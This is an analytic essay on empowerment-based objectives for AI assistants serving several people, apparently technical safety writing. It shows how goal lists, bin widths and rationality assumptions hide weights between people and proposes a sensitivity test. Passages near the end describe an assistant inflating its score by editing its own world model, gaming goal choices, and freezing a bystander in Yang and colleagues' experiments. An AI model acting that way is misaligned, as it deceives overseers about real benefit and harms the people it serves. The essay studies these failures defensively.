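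- The labels of goals do not matter, power rises with every C, and goals with the same C in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher. Power must then depend on a sum of some function f(C) over all goals.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so f(0) is 0.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power, so f must curve upward.
- Discounting every C by the same factor never changes a ranking. This leaves only powers, C^ζ with ζ above 1.
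- Power in two independent parts of life adds up, which requires the logarithm.

The axioms for C itself are less restrictive. They fix the ends of the scale and require a consistent way of calculating C from the next states, but allow many ways of spacing the values in between. Heitzig and Potham call their use of the plain discounted probability a "pragmatic choice".

The axioms also don't fix the value of ζ, which can affect who has more power. Suppose Ana can attain 8 goals with certainty, and Ben can attain any of 32 goals with 50% probability. Ana has 3 bits of power for every ζ. Ben has 3.5 bits at ζ = 1.5, 3 bits at ζ = 2 and 2 bits at ζ = 3.

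Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If each outcome instead occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does, I is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k at ζ = 2. They interpret this as the person being powerless and nature all-powerful. However, their coverage axiom requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person then always has one goal that already holds, so the value of I can never be negative. The symmetry argument therefore depends on a goal list that this axiom forbids, which makes it a weak reason for choosing a parameter that can put either Ana or Ben ahead.

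### How the measure relates to channel capacity

In the base model, I equals channel capacity if every outcome is a goal, but the two differ when outcomes are noisy. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a fully rational person, with every final outcome as a separate goal and ζ = 1, I is at least as large as capacity (Proposition 3). In the proof, Z is the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome, and I is log₂ Z. Dividing these highest probabilities by Z gives a reference distribution, and no action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under that distribution. The outcome therefore carries at most log₂ Z bits of information about the action. For the faulty light switch from the beginning, which fails one time in ten, Z is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so I is 0.85 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.53.

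For larger ζ, I is at least as large as the highest value of

I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) H(S′|A)

which is mutual information minus a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. For the switch at ζ = 2, I is 0.70 bits and the penalized capacity is 0.06. These bounds hold only for people who make no mistakes, because errors lower I but leave capacity unchanged.

The case for counting goals is strongest when many outcomes do not matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example with four possible goals and two interfaces that an assistant could provide. The first has seven switches that affect none of the goals, and it blocks the controls that do. In each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, so the capacity is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, yet no goal is attainable. The second interface freezes the switches but lets the person attain any of the four goals with certainty, and its capacity is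 only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity would choose the first interface, while one that maximizes I would choose the second, even if the first had more useless switches.

Counting goals can also detect mislabeled controls. If someone rewires a panel so that each button does what another button's label promises, capacity stays the same, because it doesn't depend on which button produces which outcome. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues with two goals, the person attains the intended goal 90% of the time with the correct wiring and never with the swapped wiring. The example assumes that the person keeps following the labels. Someone who learned the new wiring would be able to attain their goals again, and the model would have to include that learning.

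The measures can disagree even without irrelevant switches or swapped labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, and treated every outcome as a goal. The rank correlation between capacity and I (at ζ = 1) averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

### What a scale from zero to one makes comparable

Heitzig and Potham also use C's upper limit of 1 to keep one person from dominating the way a "utility monster", someone who gains enormously from every resource, would dominate a sum of utilities. In their 2025 paper, they require the attainment measure to be comparable across humans, and meet this requirement by treating goals as events that either happen or don't.

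Counting attainable goals allows a limited comparison between people. If Ana and Ben each have a 70% chance of getting the bathroom warm by eight o'clock, they score the same on that goal, even if Ben complains more loudly when it is cold. But every goal counts for up to 1, whether it is keeping a breathing machine running or turning a lamp blue. In effect, this applies the zero-to-one rule from the debate about utility to each goal separately. Giving everybody's goals equal weight is a choice made in the formula rather than a finding about Ana and Ben.

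The limit also applies to each term in the sum, not to the number of terms. With N goals on the list, the maximum of I is log₂ N, which has no upper bound as N grows. Heitzig and Potham's rule P gives less weight to people with more power, so a person with a very long list would not dominate the decision, but a person with very little power could. If Ana's list contains only 8 goals and she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attaining each, she has −16.9 bits at ζ = 2. At ξ = 1, she then contributes 125,000 to the sum in P, compared with Ben's 0.03.

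Coverage prevents this by keeping I at zero or above and limiting each person's contribution to 1, so it matters as much for fairness as the limits on C. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop coverage because they want to measure what a person's behavior reveals about goals that do not yet hold. In their version, a person who cannot attain anything on the list has a power of minus infinity, so a designer should not use that version in P.

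### Splitting goals

Treating goals as sets of states protects against one of the earlier problems, that a person's bits depend on how finely the model records the state. In the example where Ana controls three continuous quantities and Ben two, suppose each goal is to have the quantities in particular bands one unit wide. Ana then has 8 goals, or 3 bits, and Ben has 32, or 5 bits. Recording the quantities more finely doesn't change these figures, because a modeler can refine the states without narrowing the bands.

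Counting attainable goals does not protect against a modeler refining the goals themselves. Suppose the modeler splits each of Ana's 8 goals into eight versions that she can attain equally well, for example by specifying a different lamp color in each version. She now has 64 goals, or 6 bits, while Ben still has 5 bits. In general, splitting every goal into m versions with the same C adds log₂ m bits, whatever the value of ζ.

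Under P at ξ = 1, Ana's contribution to the total falls from 1/8 to 1/64, so her share falls from 0.8 to 1/3. A small gain in bits counted four times as much for her as for Ben before the split, and counts half as much afterward. If she could always choose the lamp color, her abilities have not changed, and the modeler has only started counting the colors as part of what she might want.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem in the appendix to their August 2026 paper, where they write that the need to specify a list of goals can lead to distortion and manipulation because "some goals are individuated in much more variations than others", or because some are much broader. The axioms do not help, because the first one makes power depend only on how many goals have each value of C. Two versions of a goal that differ only in lamp color therefore count as much as two entirely different goals.

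Splitting can add bits without adding any choice. The list cannot contain the same set twice, but "the front door is locked" and "the front door is locked or the porch light is broken" are different sets. They count as two goals, even though Ana attains both by turning the same key.

An uneven split also changes what the system protects for a single person. If the modeler splits only one of Ana's 8 goals into eight versions, she has 15 goals. She would then lose 1.10 bits if she could no longer attain any version of the split goal, but 0.10 bits if she could no longer attain one of her other goals. Before the split, she would have lost 0.19 bits with any one of her goals.

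Using the same list of goals for everyone would stop a modeler from describing only Ana's goals in detail, but the choice of list would still affect the weights. Suppose the list also includes 100 goals that will come about whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising or the mail arriving. Ana can then attain 108 goals and Ben 132, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 bits to 0.29, and Ana's weight per bit under P falls from 4 times Ben's to 1.22 times. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) excludes such goals from its definition of control by requiring that a goal is "not a foregone conclusion", so humanity does not control the sunrise. The formula for I has no such condition.

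Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the sum over goals with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. They propose this to let the system gradually learn what people want, but it could also make splitting harmless. If all N goals on a list are equally likely, averaging subtracts log₂ N from the person's power. Splitting each of Ana's goals into eight versions adds 3 bits to both her sum and log₂ N, so her power stays the same.

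But if Ana can attain all 8 goals on her list and Ben all 32 on his, both now have 0 bits. If they share Ben's list and Ana can attain 8 of its goals, she has −2 bits and he still has 0. The average therefore measures what fraction of a list a person can attain, and who is ahead depends on whether they share a list. When goals are split unevenly into versions, the modeler must also divide each original goal's probability among its versions, as with the reference distribution for rewards.

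### Making every state a goal

To avoid writing a separate list, the 2026 appendix suggests making each possible state of the world a goal of its own. The list then follows automatically from the model. If the possible futures branch like a tree, so that no two courses of events lead to the same state, the calculation becomes

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

The 1 counts the current state, which is already true. The sum runs over the states s′ that could come next, and Pr(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ if they try to.

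In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham advised against using single states as goals because they considered them too specific for complex environments. They also warned that the resulting list of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The formula shows why. In the table, Ana makes no mistakes, ζ is 2, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

| How the model describes Ana's evening | Channel capacity (final state) | Power if every state is a goal |
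|---|---|---|
| She picks one of 8 arrangements of the house in one step | 3 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
| She makes three two-way choices, one after another | 3 bits | log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits |
| She picks in one step, and the model also records which of 8 songs the radio happens to play in that step | 3 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| The same, but the song starts one step later | 3 bits | log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits |
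| She has no choices, and the model records seven further moments | 0 bits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |

The radio lowers Ana's power by more than 2 bits in the third row because each goal now includes a song, and whichever arrangement she chooses, she gets the right song only one time in eight. If the song starts one step later, she can attain each arrangement as a goal before the radio comes on, and the songs add a little more power. In the last row, she gains power from the passage of time alone. Even with γ = 0.99, she would have 2.90 bits without being able to change anything.

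These differences affect how the system treats people. Suppose Ben picks one of 32 arrangements in one step, which gives him 5.04 bits. Under P at ξ = 1, Ana's share of the total is 0.79 in the first row and 0.94 in the third. The system therefore favors her more because of a radio that neither of them controls.

The remedy prevents a modeler from adding goals to one person's list by hand. But it loses the protection that sets provided, because every decision the modeler makes about states and time steps now changes the goals too.

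### How rational the model assumes a person to be

C depends on what the person would do, so the system needs a model of how well people pursue their goals. In several examples, Heitzig and Potham use Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice. The person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β (beta) measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they make fewer mistakes.

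Suppose a panel has k buttons, and each one attains a different goal. For any given goal, the right button has a value of 1 and the others 0, so the person presses the right one with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and I = log₂(k p^ζ). More buttons mean more goals, but also more ways to press the wrong button. I is highest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which gives

1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

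At ζ = 2, the best number of buttons is about 19 for a person with β = 3 and about 6 for a person with β = 2.

| Buttons | Power at β = 3 | Power at β = 2 | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 bits | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 1.94 bits | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 12 | 2.32 bits | 0.95 bits | 3.58 bits |
| 19 | 2.40 bits | 0.69 bits | 4.25 bits |

Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage over capacity, which always favors more options and so could overwhelm people. But even with the best menu, which has 19 buttons, the person with β = 3 presses the right one only 53% of the time.

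Suppose the model assigns β = 3 to Ben and β = 2 to Ana. With the same six buttons, Ben has 1.9 bits and Ana has 1.1, so under P at ξ = 1, each bit counts 1.8 times as much for Ana. But according to the model, doubling the number of buttons would raise Ben's power by 0.38 bits and lower Ana's by 0.14. The system would have a reason to give Ben more buttons and, if Ana already had twelve, to take away half of hers. If her β is below 0.88, the model gives her the most power when she has a single button, which leaves her no choice.

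This could help if Ana does find large panels confusing. But if the modeler underestimated her, she would lose options she could use well, and her measured power would rise as she lost them.

Evidence about people's choices can only partly settle which β is right. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioral research that puts β between 4 and 16 when outcome values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Across that range, the power from six buttons varies only from 2.33 to 2.58 bits, but the best number of buttons varies from about 54 to almost nine million.

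A deeper problem is that people's choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of their rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that a claim about the right β therefore means nothing until someone fixes that scale. Heitzig and Potham fix it by giving every goal a value of 1. But if Ben cares 1.5 times as much about which button he presses as Ana does about hers, and they are equally careful, the system would observe the same behavior as if his β were 3 and hers 2. The strength of people's wishes, which C was supposed to leave out, would then affect C as an apparent difference in rationality.

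Duplicate actions again change the number of bits. Suppose Ben can turn the heating on or off, each is a possible goal, and β is 2. With one button for each, he has 0.63 bits. If the modeler lists three ways to turn it on, Ben has 0.51 bits, because the model now gives a higher probability to his turning it on by mistake. His capacity is 1 bit in both cases. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes a standard remedy, the nested logit model, which sorts similar actions into groups, but someone has to choose the groups.

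Another reason not to ignore mistakes is that a system that expects them can help people avoid them. Heitzig and Potham analyze a person who chooses between two tasks for the system and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the person has 0.67 bits if the system obeys at once and 0.89 bits if it first asks for confirmation. Asking twice would take too long to be worthwhile. A system that maximizes capacity would have no reason to ask at all.

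### The 2025 gridworld test

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of their objective in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated human. A locked door blocked the human's way to a goal square. The robot did not know which square was the goal, and its list of possible goals contained every open square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

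The result shows that the objective can produce several steps of useful help without the robot guessing what the human wants. An assistant that maximized capacity would probably also have opened the door, since this lets the human reach many more cells.

The experiment had only one human, so it could not test whether the numbers are comparable between people. If the modeler had split every cell into eight equally attainable goals, the human would have had 3 more bits in every situation, which would have multiplied all the robot's scores by the same constant. The robot's rule for choosing actions depends only on the ratios between scores, so the behavior it was learning would not have changed. With a second human whose goals the modeler did not split, the same change could have altered whom the robot helped. The Disempower-Grid worlds of Yang and colleagues include a bystander and would suit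 such an experiment better.

For a single person, counting goals seems better than measuring capacity, since it can ignore useless switches and account for mistakes. For several people, its main advantage is that the disputed choices are easier to discuss. Ana and Ben may have no opinion about bin widths, but they can say whether turning a lamp blue and turning it green should count as different goals. Someone still has to ask them and then keep the list of goals fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximizing this kind of measure can game the choice of goals, and Heitzig and Potham warn of goal lists that are convenient but inaccurate.

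The designer could also limit the harm from a wrong β by having the system assume the same β for everyone when it decides whom to help. The system could still use evidence about each person's mistakes to decide how many buttons to offer and when to ask for confirmation. If it underestimated Ana's rationality, she might get a simpler panel than she needs, which she could ask to change, but the error would not affect her weight relative to Ben's.

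## Testing an objective for hidden weights

None of the repairs removes the modeler's influence over how much each person counts. But someone who builds or approves an objective can find out how far that influence reaches, by changing the model on purpose and recording which decisions change with it. A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Write down each person's channel, meaning the actions, horizon, tracked variables, resolution and any noise or power limit. For a goal-based measure, write down the goal set and the assumed rationality. Note where each entry came from, such as a sensor log, an interview or a guess.
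2. List every choice that differs between people. Add any choice that is the same for everyone but affects people differently, such as a shared bin width when one person controls more quantities than another.
3. Pick a standard improvement that the system could give to anyone, such as an hour of repairs, and compute each person's implied weight for it.
4. Set a defensible range for each choice, then vary the choices within their ranges, both one at a time and together.
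5. Record which of the system's decisions change.
6. Let the system make the decisions that never change. Send the rest to a person who has the authority to decide and has to answer for the result.

Choosing the ranges in step 4 takes most of the judgment, so the tester should set them before seeing any results. For room temperature, the bin width might range from the smallest difference that any resident notices to the largest difference that no resident minds. The range should include any value whose only fault is that it gives an unwelcome answer.

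### Rankings that hold on every admissible scale

The last step relies on Sen's theory of partial comparability. Economists had usually assumed either that welfare is fully comparable between people or that it isn't comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that many of our judgments fit neither assumption, and developed a continuum of assumptions in between. For example, Sen (1999) says in his Nobel lecture that we can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't compare everyone's utility exactly.

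In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) describes a formal model that scores a situation by a weighted sum of people's welfare. We know only that the weights lie in an admissible set. One option ranks above another only if it scores higher under all weights in that set.

For two people, only the ratio of the weights matters. Let r be the weight of Ana's bits divided by the weight of Ben's. If option X gives Ana Δ_A more bits than option Y does, and gives Ben Δ_B more, then X ranks above Y when

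r Δ_A + Δ_B > 0 for every admissible r

Suppose the system can add either 3 bits for Ana or 2 bits for Ben, and let r be the weight of one of Ana's bits relative to one of Ben's. Helping Ana then scores 3r and helping Ben scores 2, so the two are equal at r = 2/3.

| Admissible values of r | Score for helping Ana | Score for helping Ben | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 3 | 2 | Ana |
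| 0.8 to 1.5 | 2.4 to 4.5 | 2 | Ana |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 6 | 2 | Neither |
| Any positive number | Any positive number | 2 | Neither |

Any two options can be ranked if only one value of r is admissible. If every positive value is admissible, one option ranks above another only when it is better for one person and no worse for the other. Sen's theory covers the cases in between.

Because the score changes linearly with r, the tester only has to check the two ends of the range. Changing the resolution or the tracked variables, however, alters the gains as well as the weights, so a decision could flip in the middle of a range and flip back before the end. For these choices, the tester should also try values in between. In either case, a ranking must hold under every admissible model.

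The aggregation rule can vary too. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) study groups whose members disagree about how much inequality matters. They represent the disagreement with a set of functions, each summed over people, and leave some situations unranked. The same approach works for Heitzig and Potham's rule P with different values of ξ, which sets how strongly the rule favors people with little power. If Ana has 12 bits and Ben has 11, P favors adding 3 bits for Ana when ξ is below 0.41 and adding 2 bits for Ben when it is above. Residents who consider any ξ between 0.5 and 2 reasonable can therefore choose Ben's 2 bits without agreeing on a value.

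### Ana and Ben under eight models

In the continuous version of the example, Ana controls three quantities, each with a range of 2 units, and Ben controls two, with ranges of 4 and 8. Suppose the tester considers two lists of variables, one with only these features of the house and one that adds dinner guests, which gives Ana 16 more options to combine with the rest and Ben none. The bins are either one unit or an eighth of a unit wide. The aggregation rule is either the sum of bits or P at ξ = 1. This makes eight models, and the tester runs three decisions through each of them:

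- Wider ranges: the system can double every range that Ana controls or every range that Ben controls.
- Repair: a fault has frozen all three of Ana's quantities, another has halved one of Ben's ranges, and there is time to fix only one of them.
- New dial: the system can double every range that Ana controls or give Ben a dial for a new quantity with a range of 2 units.

The last three columns show whom the system would help.

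| Tracked variables | Bin width | Rule | Wider ranges | Repair | New dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 unit | Sum | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| House | 1 unit | P | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| House | 1/8 unit | Sum | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| House | 1/8 unit | P | Ben | Ana | Ben |
| House and guests | 1 unit | Sum | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| House and guests | 1 unit | P | Ben | Ana | Ben |
| House and guests | 1/8 unit | Sum | Ana | Ana | Ben |
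| House and guests | 1/8 unit | P | Ben | Ana | Ben |

Only the repair decision stays the same across all the modeling choices tested. It is the closest of the three to Nero and the Romans, because Ana has lost control of everything in the house and Ben has lost one bit. But the result holds only for the range the tester chose. With guests, one-unit bins and P, fixing Ana's fault scores 3.83 and fixing Ben's scores 3.42. If Ana had more than 28 options for dinner instead of 16, fixing Ben's fault would score higher. The tester should therefore report how far each choice can move before a decision flips, and ask whether a long guest list is a good reason to leave someone without heating.

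A tester who varied one choice at a time would wrongly call the decision about wider ranges settled. It still favors Ana if only the variables, the bins or the rule differ from the top row, but three combinations of these changes favor Ben. Under P, adding guests to the model cuts Ana's implied weight for this improvement from 7.4 to 0.21 with one-unit bins and from 0.50 to 0.02 with finer bins. Under the sum, her weight stays at 1.5. If the residents have good reasons to adopt the sum, the decision is settled in Ana's favor; otherwise, a person makes it.

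The new dial has 2 positions with one-unit bins and 16 with the finer ones. Even with the sum, someone would still have to decide whether the extra positions matter.

The result of a vote among the models depends on which models the tester happened to write down. With the current eight, Ana would get the wider ranges by five to three. Adding the minimum as another aggregation rule would add four more models, three of which favor Ben, and the vote would be tied at six to six.

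### What a wide range costs

The wider the admissible range of r, the fewer decisions the AI system can settle. As a rough illustration, suppose each decision is between helping Ana and helping Ben, and each gain is equally likely to be any size up to the same maximum. If r can be anything from 1/m to m, the share of decisions that remain unsettled is 1 − 1/m.

| Admissible values of r | Unsettled decisions |
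|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 50% |
| 0.25 to 4 | 75% |
| 0.1 to 10 | 90% |

Sen says that rather limited comparability will often be enough to reach a decision. Pivato gives examples from public policy, such as moving wealth from the fabulously rich to the very poor or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. But he also says that precise comparisons may be impossible between people in roughly equal circumstances, and many people who share a house are in that position. The test will probably settle emergencies and leave most questions of convenience open. This is less of a loss than the percentages suggest, because people can often settle questions of convenience by taking turns.

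A slight improvement to one option would break a tie, but it may not settle a decision between unranked options. With r between 0.5 and 2, the decision stays unsettled even if Ana's gain rises from 3 bits to 3.1. A system that treats unranked options as interchangeable can make things worse. Suppose it plans to add 3 bits for Ana, switches to adding 2 bits for Ben, and then switches to a cheaper job that adds 2.5 bits for Ana. Neither switch was ranked as a mistake, but Ana ends up with less than under the original plan and Ben gains nothing. Once a person has chosen between unranked options, the system should keep to that choice until a person changes it.

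If the system changes nothing while it waits for an answer, it favors whoever already has more control. The residents can reduce the waiting by deciding some kinds of cases in advance, for example by agreeing that nobody gets a new dial until the heating works in every bedroom. A designer may instead want to narrow the ranges so that the system sends people fewer questions, but doing so without new evidence or an open agreement would bring back the hidden weights.

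### Errors from estimation

So far, the tester has known each person's table of probabilities. A real system usually has to estimate the table from records of what people did and what happened next. The obvious method is to count how often each outcome followed each action and put these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. But even if a person's actions make no difference, some outcomes will follow some actions more often than others by chance, so the result overstates the person's influence.

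Neuroscientists have the same problem when they estimate how much information brain cells carry. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average error so that researchers could subtract it, an idea that Panzeri and Treves (1996) trace back to work by Miller in 1955. If every outcome can follow every action, the estimate is too high by about

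(|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of outcomes and N the number of observations. With 5 actions and 25 outcomes, the error is 0.07 bits for 1,000 observations and 0.7 bits for 100. The formula is only a rough guide at 100 observations, because the table then has more cells than data. If the actions have no effect and all actions and outcomes are equally likely, a direct calculation gives about 0.8 bits.

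People with little data therefore look more empowered than they are. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal influence, but the system has 100 observations of her and 1,000 of him. The formula gives her an estimate 0.62 bits higher than his. Under P at ξ = 1, each of her bits then counts 0.65 times as much as one of his. New residents, visitors, and anyone who has refused sensors in their room would be at the same disadvantage.

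The error also depends on how much control a person has. If each action has one certain result, the frequencies give a slightly low estimate instead of a high one. The method therefore overstates the empowerment of people whose actions have the least effect.

One precaution is to use the same number of observations for everyone, even if that means ignoring most of Ben's. Another is to pair each person's actions with outcomes in random order and run the estimator again. The shuffled data contain no real influence, so any bits that remain are roughly the size of the error. Subtracting them helps, but Paninski (2003) proved that common estimators, if misapplied, can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data. *Limitations to Estimating Mutual Information in Large Neural Populations* describes the worst case, in which there are so many possible states that none occurs twice and the estimate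 equals the entropy of the input, whatever the real relationship is. This happened with the new resident in the earlier example, who got 4.9 bits from 30 actions with random results.

Neural networks can estimate empowerment without counting, but the common methods limit how high the estimate can go. A contrastive estimator trains a network to pick out, from a batch of possible future states, the one that actually followed. Picking correctly from K candidates takes log₂ K bits, so the estimate cannot exceed 8 bits for a batch of 256. If Ana's true empowerment is 9 bits and Ben's is 12, both estimates will be 8 bits or less, and the system's objective will rise little or not at all when it gives either of them more.

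*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains its networks with infoNCE, a contrastive method of this kind. Its reward is not directly subject to the ceiling, because it is the difference between two learned quantities, one that takes the human's action into account and one that doesn't. But this difference may be off by an unknown constant. The paper points out that the constant does not affect which behavior is best, which is true with one human. If a designer trained separate networks for Ana and Ben, each could have a different constant. The sum of the two values would still rank options correctly as long as both people stayed in the house, but P and the minimum might not. If Ben could leave and his constant were 0.2, even the sum would rise by 0.2 for every step he stayed at home, which would give the system a reason to keep him there.

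Du and colleagues used the variance of a person's final states in their lunar lander experiment, and variance is not measured in bits. Suppose Ana can reach two spots 10 meters apart, and Ben can reach 11 spots one meter apart along the same line. If each uses every spot equally often, Ana's variance is 25 square meters and Ben's is 10, although Ana has 1 bit of empowerment and Ben has 3.46. Measuring in feet would multiply both variances by almost 11. Variance can still tell an assistant whether one person is less confined than before, which is all that experiment required, but summing it across people would give Ana the larger share without a good reason.

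### Warning signs

Some hidden weights are easier to find by changing one fact about a simulated person and computing that person's weight again. Four facts deserve a check in almost any system:

- Data volume: estimate Ben's empowerment from a tenth of his records. If his weight changes much, it partly reflects how long the system has watched him.
- Wealth: let Ana spend ten times as much. If the model records her balance to the euro, she gains 3.3 bits, and at ξ = 1 each of her bits counts a tenth as much under P as before.
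- Disability: compare two people who can bring about the same things in a day, one on foot and one in a wheelchair. If their bits differ, the horizon or the sampling method is probably at fault.
- Interface: let one person tap through ten menus and the other say one sentence with the same result. Their bits should be equal.

A weight may follow one of these facts by design. P, for instance, is meant to favor someone who really can do less because of a disability. The weight is suspect if it changes when only the measurement has changed, or if it moves in the opposite direction from the one the designer intended. For example, a rule meant to protect the least powerful could pass over a disabled resident because the system has few records of her and so overestimates her influence.

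### Convenient models and later changes

Heitzig and Potham call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make their whole approach fail. They warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets, and so to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. In a convenient model, people appear to have plenty of power already, or it seems easy for the system to give them more.

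Changing the model can be a much easier way to raise P than helping anyone. In the base model, P is 2.68. If an update starts recording which of 8 colors Ana has chosen for her lamp, her empowerment goes from 3 bits to 6 and P rises to 4.42, though nothing in the house has changed. Doubling every range she controls would raise P by the same amount. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a related warning that an agent able to restrict the information in its own observations might raise its reward without helping the human.

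The designer can remove this incentive by splitting any rise in the score into two parts:

total change = [P_new(after) − P_new(before)] + [P_new(before) − P_old(before)]

"Old" and "new" are the two versions of the model, and "before" and "after" are the situations in the house. The left bracket measures what happened to Ana and Ben according to the new model. The right bracket measures only the change of model, so the system should get no credit for it.

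The designer also has to decide who may change the model once the system is running. The manufacturer can change it with an update, an electrician by installing a device that registers itself, the AI system by learning, and Ben by editing it if he manages the household account. Under P, Ben could raise his priority by deleting his car from the list of things he controls, because he would then look less powerful. Under the sum, this would not help him, but he could ask for a new slider and have the system record its position in very fine steps.

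People should therefore need someone else's approval to change their own descriptions, and the AI system should be able to propose changes but not adopt them. A log should show who approved each change and why. Ana and Ben could approve changes together, with someone else speaking for visitors.

An objective needs retesting when the assistant gains new abilities, even if the model of the people stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal, using the same layouts for both. When the assistants could only push boxes, the empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 43% of layouts and the goal-inferring one did so in 49%, not a significant difference. When they could move any box and freeze the bystander, the rates were 27% for the empowerment-maximizing assistant and 96% for the goal-inferring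 one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it, while the other assistant's calculations already modeled those movements as random. Testing only the box-pushing assistants would have given little reason to worry about the choice of objective.
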